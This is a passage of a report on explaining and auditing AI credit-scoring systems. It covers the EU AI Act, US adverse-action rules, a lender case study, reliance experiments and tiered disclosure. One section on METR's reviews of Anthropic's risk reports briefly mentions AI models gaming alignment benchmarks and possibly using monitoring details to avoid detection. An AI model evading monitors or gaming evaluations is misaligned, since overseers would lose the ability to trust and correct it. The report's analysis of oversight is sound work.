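- **The role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure.** At the lender, the model produces a score, a clerk normally refuses anyone below 0.80, and the manager can overrule the result.
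- **The main elements of the decision.** For this applicant, they would include the missed payment and the short time at her address, and also anything the clerk considered that the model didn't.

As with the municipality's recruitment tool, an explanation of the model alone can't supply the first item. Article 86 also puts the duty to explain on whoever made the decision. CK spent years in dispute with a credit agency, but under this article she could have asked the phone operator for an explanation. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated decisions.

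Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. That postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter.

But applicants may get little from it for now. The rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that none of its systems legally count as high-risk yet. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III's starting date, unless they significantly change a system's design from that date onwards. If that date is December 2027, as the postponement suggests, the exemption covers practically every private credit-scoring system in use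 today. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

On the reading above, the lender's 2023 model would be exempt until the developers substantially redesign it after December 2027, though a court may read these provisions more generously. The lender could still answer the two questions voluntarily, and its half-page record already contains the answers.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

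In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that refuses an application to give the specific reasons, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks for them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, has explained how it applies to AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) states that lenders with complex models may not tick reasons on the agency's sample form if those reasons don't accurately describe the case.

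The status of such guidance has become harder to follow. Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* (2026) mentions that the agency withdrew a number of documents in May 2025, many of them on this law. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), the agency issued a new circular on 5 May 2026 with much the same message, that lenders must give specific, accurate reasons even if their model is proprietary or impossible to interpret. That trade magazine is this report's only source for the circular, but the duty itself comes from the law and the regulation.

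Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group more than others. An applicant who learns that a short stay at her address counted against her has therefore lost one argument for challenging the use of that feature.

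The American duty has a practical advantage over CK's right because applicants don't first have to prove that the decision was fully automated. But even a specific reason that is accurate about the model can rest on a false entry, as "missed payment" would for the phone applicant.

### Two letters to the same applicant

The lender's first draft uses only the feature attribution:

> We cannot offer you a phone contract. Our computer model gave you a lower score than our average applicant. The factors that lowered your score, from most to least important, were your short time at your current address (−0.50), missed payments (−0.40) and your income (−0.20). Your level of debt raised it slightly (+0.10).

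The second draft starts from what she might do next:

> On 3 June 2026, our clerk Jonas Weber refused your application for a phone contract at 30 euros a month. He followed a computer score, which puts your chance of repaying at 73%. We normally require 80%. We built the model with data on car loans, so it may be less accurate for phones. Please check the information we used: one missed payment (entered by our staff on 12 May 2026), one year at your address, an income of 30,000 euros a year, and debt of 7,500 euros (25% of your income). You would have passed without the missed payment, so please tell us if it is a mistake. Under our current rules, you would also pass with an income of about 37,300 euros and the same debt, or after five years at your address if nothing else changes. To correct anything, you can call Eva Lang, a senior clerk, on extension 214. She will look for the unpaid bill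 behind the missed payment entry. If she can't find one, she will delete the entry and run the score again. If you disagree for another reason, she will pass your comments to the manager in charge of lending, who can overrule the score.

Both letters are faithful to the model, but they leave the applicant with different options.

| What she might want to do | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
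| Notice the false entry | Possible, if she doesn't stop at the first reason | Easy, because the entry comes first, with its date |
| Find out whether it decided the case | No | Yes, she would have passed without it |
| Get it corrected | She has to find out whom to ask | She calls Eva Lang |
| Object to the use of car loans | She doesn't know about them | She can send her comments to the manager |
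| Plan another application | She knows what counted, but not how much would be enough | She has two targets, as long as the rules stay the same |

The first letter has some use. It mentions missed payments, so an applicant who is sure she has always paid may well object. It also comes closer than the second letter to giving the weights the Bayreuth court wanted. The lender could offer the attribution as an extra page for anyone who asks.

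The second letter seems closer to what the CJEU described, because it shows which data the lender used and how different data would have changed the result. It also covers both parts of Article 86. Jonas Weber's name matters less than Eva Lang's, and a lender that wants to protect its clerks from angry calls could replace it with "a clerk".

Applicants could use the second letter to work out the lender's formula. The formula has five unknown numbers, a constant and four weights, and each letter provides one equation because it contains a score and four inputs. Five applicants with sufficiently different data could therefore compare letters and roughly calculate the weights. A lender worried about this can leave out the percentage and keep everything else. People might also lie about how long they have lived somewhere once they know that it counts, but they would learn that from the first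 letter too, and the lender can ask for proof.

The more serious drawback is the staff time required. In the trial month, 300 of the 1,000 applicants scored below the cut-off. If each had received this letter and spent ten minutes on the phone with Eva Lang, she would have needed 50 hours. Most people probably wouldn't call, but the lender has to give her time for those who do, and permission to change the files.

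## Explaining a system to regulators and auditors

Eva Lang can correct one applicant's file, but nothing in the file shows whether the lender is unfair to recent movers as a group. Regulators and auditors have to answer questions like that. They check whether an organisation's claims about its system are true, look for patterns across many decisions, and work out who is responsible. A clear description of the system helps them start, but they also need evidence they can test, because whoever wrote the description usually has a stake in the result.

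McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, distinguish regulators, who approve systems and oversee their use, from accident investigators and the courts. They point out that explanation methods describe a model without justifying it. A feature gets a large weight because it improved accuracy during training, but people chose the training data and decided when the results were good enough. McDermid and colleagues write that "People, and not (just) systems, are answerable", so regulators, investigators and courts also need an account of the human decisions.

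At the lender, an auditor can trace the weight on the address to the car loans, and the car loans to the manager who chose them in 2023. The record gives the manager's reason, but someone could have written that entry last week, after a complaint, so an auditor would ask for evidence beyond the record.

| The lender's claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The car-loan target was a stopgap. | Messages between the manager and the developers from 2023 |
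| Staff don't just follow the score. | The log of overruled scores, and how long clerks spent on each application |
| Entries in the files are correct. | A random sample of files, checked against the unpaid bills |
| Refusal letters give the true reasons. | The formula and inputs, to recalculate a random sample of letters |

CK, the phone customer in Austria, couldn't make the last of these checks herself.

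### Auditing the trial month

The regulator asked whether the lender wrongly refuses some groups more often than others. Data from the month when the lender accepted all 1,000 applicants make it possible to answer this for people who had moved within two years.

| | Recent movers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Scored 0.80 or above, so the model would accept them | 90 (45%) | 610 (76%) |
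| Defaulted | 27 (13.5%) | 114 (14.3%) |
| Repaid | 173 | 686 |
| Repaid, but the model would have refused them | 87 (50% of those who repaid) | 107 (16% of those who repaid) |

Recent movers defaulted slightly less often than everyone else, so a higher risk of default doesn't explain the gap in acceptance rates. Among people who paid their bills, the model would have refused half of the recent movers and about one in six of the others. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 27 to 43, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

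If the regulator had instead collected an explanation for each of the 300 applicants whose scores were too low, it could have counted the 110 recent movers and seen that the address had lowered their scores. It still couldn't have found the 87 who would pay, because an attribution is the same whether or not the person later pays. The regulator therefore couldn't have used the explanations to tell whether the model was detecting bad risks or turning away good customers.

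Individual explanations can also leave out a group the auditor needs to know about. Recent movers might mostly be young, and age discrimination is often illegal, but the formula doesn't contain age, so no attribution would include it. To compare outcomes by age, the auditor would have to match the decisions with dates of birth from another record.

The lender's normal records wouldn't have settled the matter either. In an ordinary month, the lender would have accepted only applicants with high enough scores, who were 90 of the recent movers and 610 of the others. Four of those movers (4.4%) and 31 of the others (5.1%) would have defaulted, and the lender could have truthfully reported that the two groups of customers repay about equally well.

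In an ordinary month, nobody would have known whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. The share of good customers wrongly refused among movers could have been anywhere from 0%, if all 110 refused movers would have defaulted, to 56% (110 of 196), if all would have repaid. The same calculation for everyone else gives a range from 0% to 25%. Because the ranges overlap, an auditor with every record from that month couldn't have told which group the lender treated worse.

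The audit tests only the score, which clerks can overrule. In the past year they overruled 20% of refusals of recent movers and 5% of other refusals, so the real gap is probably smaller. Having moved recently is also not a protected characteristic in most discrimination law. If the lender closed the gap completely by accepting all 110 movers with low scores, it would earn 5,220 euros from those who paid and lose 9,200 on the 23 who didn't.

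Lowering the cut-off to 0.70 for recent movers, as the manager is considering, would reduce wrongful refusals from 87 to 49, which is 28% of the movers who repaid. In the trial month this would also have raised profits, so the regulator could reasonably ask the lender to make the change or explain why not.

### How New York investigated the Apple Card

An inquiry into the Apple Card began in November 2019, after a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple reported something similar, and the complaints grew into an allegation that the card's algorithm discriminated against women.

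Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the Apple Card, made the credit decisions. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the regulator examined them. The regulator obtained several thousand pages of records and written answers from Apple and the bank, met representatives of both, and interviewed customers who had complained. It also analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints.

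The department looked for two kinds of discrimination. The first is disparate treatment, where a lender deliberately judges women by a different standard. Investigators found no such policy and no sign of one in practice. The second is disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule produces unequal results. To test for this, the department's statisticians used regression, which compares applicants who are alike in other respects. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

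Finally, the department asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. For each decision, the bank could identify the factors behind it, such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its policy. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

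The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the bank's customer service and transparency. The bank had always been able to explain these decisions but had not explained them to the customers. American law required it to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for setting a low limit. Within days of the first complaints, the bank raised both wives' limits to match their husbands' and stopped making customers wait six months to appeal. In June 2020 it and Apple introduced a programme that gave some rejected applicants steps to follow to qualify. By the time of the department's report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card.

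This is good evidence against the simplest version of the allegation, that the bank gave women worse terms than men with the same finances. It is weaker evidence that the bank's criteria were fair, because the result of a regression depends on which factors are held constant. At the phone lender, an auditor who compared only applicants with the same income, debt, missed payments and years at their address would find no difference, since the formula gives identical inputs identical scores. The gap between recent movers and everyone else would appear only if the auditor stopped holding years at address constant.

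Something similar could happen with women whose credit histories are short because the mortgage is in their husband's name. The department acknowledged this kind of problem when it warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. It also warned that its findings about one card didn't show that access to credit was equal.

The published analysis also covers the bank's decisions but not who repaid, so it has no figure comparable to the 87 good customers the lender's model would have refused. The department did not publish the regression's equation, its coefficients or the method it used to identify applicants' sex, so another team couldn't repeat the test from the report. Readers have to trust the department's statisticians, though the department had no obvious reason to protect the bank.

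### What the AI Act lets authorities see

The EU's AI Act should make some of this evidence easier to obtain. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation has to contain. If the lender had to comply, its main entries might be:

| Annex IV asks for | The lender's entry |
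|---|---|
| The system's purpose, provider and version | Scoring phone contracts, with the version of the formula |
| Main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the system optimises | Repayment of car loans, chosen because of the launch date |
| Where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned them | 12,000 car loans, with no refused applicants |
| Test methods and results, in dated and signed reports | Results for car loans, then the trial month |
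| Accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable risks of discrimination | Wrongful refusals of 50% and 16% |
| Human oversight | What clerks can correct and when the manager can overrule a score |
| Changes over the system's life, and a plan for monitoring it | Removing the address, and the trial that compares the two formulas |

Most of these entries concern decisions, data and tests. Model-level explanation is relevant mainly where the annex covers the system's logic and the technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. The signed test reports are particularly useful because an auditor can ask the signer how they got the result.

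Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law requires. Six months would be too short for the lender, because its comparison of the two formulas needs a year of payments. If it deleted the logs after six months, it could lose the scores before it knew who had paid.

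Authorities that enforce the Act can demand full access to the documentation and the training and testing data, as far as their work requires it. They can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance and tests based on the other material haven't settled the matter. This order makes sense because the lender's code is one line long, and reading it wouldn't have revealed the 87 good customers. The authorities must also protect trade secrets, which removes one reason for a company to refuse to cooperate.

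But an authority may not read any of this before something goes wrong, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also postponed the duties on documentation and logs, to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, delays in writing the technical standards contributed to the postponement. Only a limited number of countries had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, so in some places it isn't yet clear whom an auditor or a complainant should approach.

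The same amendments extend the simplified form for technical documentation, already open to small and medium-sized companies, to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to 150 million euros. A new Article 4a could also help auditors directly. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, it lets providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Providers and deployers don't have to run such checks, but it is now harder for them to cite data protection law as a reason not to.

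### Supervisors and models that are hard to explain

Financial supervisors have been moving away from the idea that a bank must be able to explain every model fully. Staff at the BIS argued in 2025 that supervisors could accept a complex model that performs better but is harder to explain, as long as the bank manages the risks. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggested restricting use to certain kinds of lending or setting a minimum for the result. The Financial Stability Board's draft practices similarly let a firm make up for poor explainability with stricter controls.

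The lender's case supports this shift. A supervisor who checked only for explainability would have approved a model that anyone can recalculate by hand, even though it turns away half of the good customers who have just moved. A black box with a lower rate of wrongful refusals might have treated applicants better. But the supervisor would need to see that rate, and a bank can calculate it only by finding out what happens to some of the people it would normally refuse. Accepting less explanation therefore makes sense only when the supervisor gets more test data in return.

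### What METR saw behind the redactions

Evidence about the most advanced AI models is much harder to test. The lender could wait and see who paid, but waiting to see whether a model causes a catastrophe is too dangerous. Instead, the companies that build these models publish arguments that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August does this at length. One appendix describes how the company monitors its staff's use of the models, with automated checks after the event and measures that block some actions. The public version has redactions.

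METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. (Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

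The reason the risk is low affects what a reader should expect from the next model. Monitoring might continue to keep the risk low, but if the risk is low only because the current model's capabilities are limited, the same can't be assumed of a more capable one. Someone who had only the public report could have agreed with METR that the risk was low but been wrong about why.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on the internal report, so they didn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, and those changes didn't affect the review's conclusions.

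METR then got much deeper access for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Here too, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares the two. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant but below a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

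The public sentence was consistent with the estimate but didn't say how close it was to the cutoff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check much less this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

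### Deciding who sees what

Companies have some better reasons for secrecy than others. Publishing the lender's audit table might hurt the lender's reputation but would harm nobody else. If the lender published the rule its clerks use to choose payslips for closer inspection, that would help people with forged payslips. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI models could similarly help an attacker, or even a model, avoid detection. Commercial secrecy deserves less weight when the reader is a regulator who must keep the material confidential.

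The usual answer is tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. The lender could publish the system's purpose and target and its rates of wrongful refusal. Each applicant would also see their own data and the reasons for the decision. An independent auditor would get the formula, the overruled scores and all 1,000 trial records without names, and the regulator could ask for the names as well.

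Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would be useful to malicious actors. Anthropic therefore gives a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR publishes its conclusions. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. Earlier, in March, Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

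Tiered transparency works only if people in the bottom tier can trust those in the middle tier. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this is enough for the most advanced models. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned to game them in training. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgment.

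The objection is much stronger for these models than for the lender. Two competent auditors with the lender's 1,000 records would both count 87 wrongful refusals, so the public loses little if only one of them sees the records. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. More than one group should read evidence like that. If the public can't see it, a second team of evaluators with no ties to the first could at least examine it and publish its own view.

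It also matters who decides what belongs in each tier. New York's financial regulator had legal powers over Goldman Sachs when it investigated the bank. METR depends on permission, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models. In CK's case, an authority or a court decides which trade secrets she may see, whereas Anthropic decides what to redact from METR's findings. A regulator or another independent body could decide on the redactions instead, without making more evidence public than security allows.

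## Testing whether an explanation works

The lender's long letter to the refused applicant looks better than the short one with feature attributions, but the lender hasn't yet tested either on people who might receive one.

An explanation can succeed in five separate ways, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in the others.

| Measure | What it asks | How the lender could check |
|---|---|---|
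| Faithfulness | Does the explanation match what the system did? | Recalculate the letter from the formula and the inputs. |
| Comprehension | Can the reader explain what it means? | Ask applicants whether they would have passed without the missed payment. |
| Decision quality | Does the reader make better decisions? | Have clerks decide on files from the trial month, when the lender learned who paid. |
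| Appropriate reliance | Does the reader follow the system when it is right and reject it when it is wrong? | Count those decisions separately for right and wrong scores. |
| Successful contesting | Do people get wrong results corrected? | Count how many wrong entries applicants report, and how many staff then fix. |

Trust is not on the list, although researchers often ask about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. It warns that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. In 20 of the studies, people made their own decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Recording the first decision matters because a clerk who would have refused the applicant anyway hasn't relied on the score.

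### More trust, worse reliance

Suppose two groups of clerks decide on old applications in this way. One group sees only the score, and the other also sees the feature attributions. In each group, the clerks at first disagree with the score on 40 files, and the score is right on 20 of those 40.

| | Score only | Score and attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the score (out of 7) | 4.6 | 5.8 |
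| Switched to the score when it was right (of 20) | 12 | 15 |
| Kept their own decision when the score was wrong (of 20) | 14 | 7 |
| Right in the end (of 40) | 26 | 22 |

The attributions lead clerks to accept three more correct scores and seven more wrong ones. A lender that only surveyed its clerks would miss the additional errors and consider the attributions a success.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem too. If the clerks behaved at the same rates but the score was right on 60 of 80 disagreements, the group with attributions would make 52 correct decisions and the other group 50. The clerks with attributions would still catch only half as many of the score's mistakes as the other group.

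*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people who used a conversational assistant that explained an AI system's advice. Those who trusted the system more agreed with it more often and were less likely to stick to a correct decision when its advice was wrong. The researchers think better understanding and higher trust partly explain why people over-relied on the system.

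### Clear models and strange apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some had no help, and the others saw predictions from a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. For ordinary apartments, all four versions made the same predictions, so only the presentation could affect people's answers.

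People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed that model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden followed theirs, although following it would have made them more accurate.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and priced it much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 was on their screens. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices had the same result.

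The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In another experiment, people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of showing the weights essentially disappeared.

The participants were lay people working for a flat fee, so the experiments are weak evidence about a data scientist who spends a week checking a model. They are more relevant to a clerk with a queue of applications. The lender's formula is as clear as the apartment model, so the lender's clerks would probably gain more from making their own decision first and seeing a warning about unusual files than from seeing the four weights.

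### When explanations add accuracy

A person and an AI system might also do better together than either would alone. This was difficult in earlier studies because the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) used tasks on which the two were about equally accurate. About 100 people in each group judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test.

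On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence level reached 89%, and those who also saw which words had influenced the AI reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when the researchers wrote them by hand.

This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes. People also liked the best explanations, even though they didn't benefit from them. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw handwritten explanations that varied with the AI's confidence found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the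 confidence level.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations do help. They suspected that people accept wrong advice when checking it takes too much effort. In their first study, 340 people had to pick the correct exit from a maze with four exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

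In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits, and they also seemed to find the right one more often. The researchers then gave 170 other people the route in words ("left, up, right"). These people accepted wrong exits more often than those with the highlighted route, and about as often as those with no explanation.

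An explanation plausibly reduces over-reliance if checking it is much easier than doing the task from scratch, although mazes are very different from most real decisions. Anyone can see when a route through a maze crosses a wall. An applicant can't check a value of −0.50 for "years at address" in the same way, but she can check "one missed payment, entered on 12 May" because she knows whether she paid.

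### The evidence by 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Most of the benefit came from the advice, because they did better than people who received advice without an explanation by only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with advice and an explanation would outscore a random person with advice alone about 53 times in 100.

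Even this may overstate the benefit, which was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, small enough to be due to chance. The type of explanation didn't matter significantly either, with estimates of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These experiments don't prove that counterfactuals work, but counterfactuals could still help a refused applicant, who wants to know what to do next and isn't classifying anything.

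Raees and Papangelis found more promising results for methods that make people think, such as having them wait before they see an explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such methods made people reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 relied on lay people or crowdworkers, and seven only simulated the AI, so doctors or loan officers may behave differently.

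Testing explanations matters more with language models because they often explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a language model that was right half the time. When the model was right and gave no sources, an explanation raised the share of people who agreed with it from 67% to 78%. Explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

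Links to sources and self-contradictory explanations both made people less likely to accept wrong answers. One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. A reader can check the claim against those figures in a few seconds. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction, so readers can't count on finding one.

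Persuasive text had a similar effect in a field experiment. In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Evaluators with AI recommendations did better than those without. Those who also read a written rationale followed the AI more often than those who saw only its recommendations, but their decisions were no better. There were also signs that the rationales led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential more often.

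### Testing context against the model

Few experiments compare contextual information with a model-level explanation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published what seems to be the closest one, a trial on credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to judge five decisions about invented applicants and to challenge any that seemed wrong. Three of the five were wrongful refusals.

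The researchers randomly gave each person one of four explanations. A "data list" showed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from, and the average for past applicants. A "feature list" showed only the features the algorithm had considered, how important they were, and whether they helped or hurt. The third explanation combined the two, and the fourth added the exact rule to that combination.

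| | Data list | Feature list | Both | Both and the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on a wrong entry | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Average share of all five decisions judged correctly | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

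People who learned more about the algorithm's logic were more confident but made worse judgments. They had understood some of the logic, since they were 16 to 18 percentage points better at naming the most important feature. Belton and colleagues suggest that they checked whether the algorithm had followed its logic but forgot to ask whether that logic made sense. About 94% of every group accepted the one correct refusal, so the data list didn't just make people complain more.

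This study is good evidence against assuming that more detail about the model helps people contest decisions. It is weaker evidence for contextual transparency, because the data list left out most of the context, such as who was responsible. The researchers also used their own simplified model of late payments to decide which refusals were wrong, and they had no comparison group that received no explanation.

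There is even less evidence on social transparency, because no published experiment seems to have compared a history of colleagues' decisions with a feature attribution.

### How explanations fail

The easiest way to detect overload is to give some people less information. If they catch mistakes that people with more information miss, the extra information is doing harm. In the apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments. There may have been mild overload in the FCA trial, where slightly fewer people spotted the wrong entry with the data list than with the shorter feature list.

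People have false confidence when they think they understand an explanation better than they do. Kaur and colleagues found this among data scientists, so expertise doesn't prevent it. A lender that asks applicants "Was this letter clear?" should also ask them a question about its content that has a right answer.

An explanation can also be plausible but name the wrong cause, so a reader who fixes that cause gets the same result. A developer can check for this by changing the named cause in the input and running the model again. *Imperfections of XAI*, a study with 136 participants, found that incorrect explanations affected how people relied on an AI and how well they performed with it. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) shows that explanations can be made to hide what a model does. Readers can't detect this by reading the explanation more carefully,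 so someone with access to the model has to test separately whether the explanation matches what the model does.

Finally, an organisation can release everything it has and claim to be open, while leaving readers to find the one page they need. Signs of this include long reading times, readers who give up, and corrections that come mostly from confident, well-educated people.

Experiments tend to miss this burden because participants are paid to read. Participants in the FCA trial also earned money for correct answers. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) for the American defence research agency DARPA, adds that experimenters often leave participants to work out an explanation for themselves and don't acknowledge doing so. It calls for researchers to report their instructions, tasks and control conditions in full, and to evaluate people and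 the AI working together.

### Seeing a system and governing it

An explanation could pass all of these tests and still change very little. In 2016, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised the ideal of transparency itself. As Murray-Rust and colleagues summarise the argument, the ideal equates seeing with knowing, depends on a system staying the same while people examine it, and leaves out the power the system has over those people.

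The lender illustrates all three points. Anyone could have seen that its formula gave 0.10 for each year at an address, but not the likely reason, which was that reminders went to old addresses. By the time an applicant has understood the formula, the developers may have replaced it. Even if she understands it perfectly, the lender still decides whether she gets a phone. Ananny and Crawford therefore want people to look *across* a system, at how its people, organisations and software affect each other, as well as into it.

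Murray-Rust and colleagues accept much of this criticism and respond by calling transparency meaningful only if it also supports action. One of their examples is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which gave workers no way to share information about the people who hired them. Outsiders built a site called Turkopticon, where workers could report bad employers. The site helped workers, who had less power than the employers, to see how employers behaved and to act together for better jobs.

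This reply answers part of the criticism, because if the applicant can get a false entry deleted, she has some power over the result as well as a view of it. But she has no say over whether the lender should use car loans to judge phone customers, and neither would a hundred applicants with excellent letters unless they organised or a regulator stepped in. The system can also still change, so the lender has to update and retest its letters whenever it changes the formula.

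### A test plan for the lender's letters

The lender can test its letters on people playing the part of an applicant, because it then knows which entries are wrong.

| Part of the test | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,260 adults who applied for a loan or phone contract in the past year, including people who find official letters hard to read |
| Task | Each person gets one refusal letter and the applicant's bank statements, tenancy agreement and payslip. For half of them, the statements show that the applicant never missed a payment. They have a week to do whatever they think the applicant should do, including nothing. |
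| Comparison | The short letter, the short letter plus Eva Lang's phone number, or the long letter, at random. All three show the lender's general number. |
| Main outcome | The share of people with a wrong entry who report it to someone who can correct it |
| Other outcomes | Whether they know what the score predicts, how confident they are, how long they take, and how many dispute a correct entry |
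| Failure | The long letter doesn't clearly beat the short one on the main outcome, or it raises disputes over correct entries by more than 10 percentage points. |

Before the test, someone outside the development team should recalculate the figures in each letter, so that no participant receives one that misstates how the system reached its decision. All participants should get the same pay whatever they do, because real applicants aren't paid to read carefully.

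The long letter differs from the short one in many ways, so the test also includes a short letter with a phone number to measure the effect of adding the number alone. If this letter works as well as the long one, the lender should send it instead.

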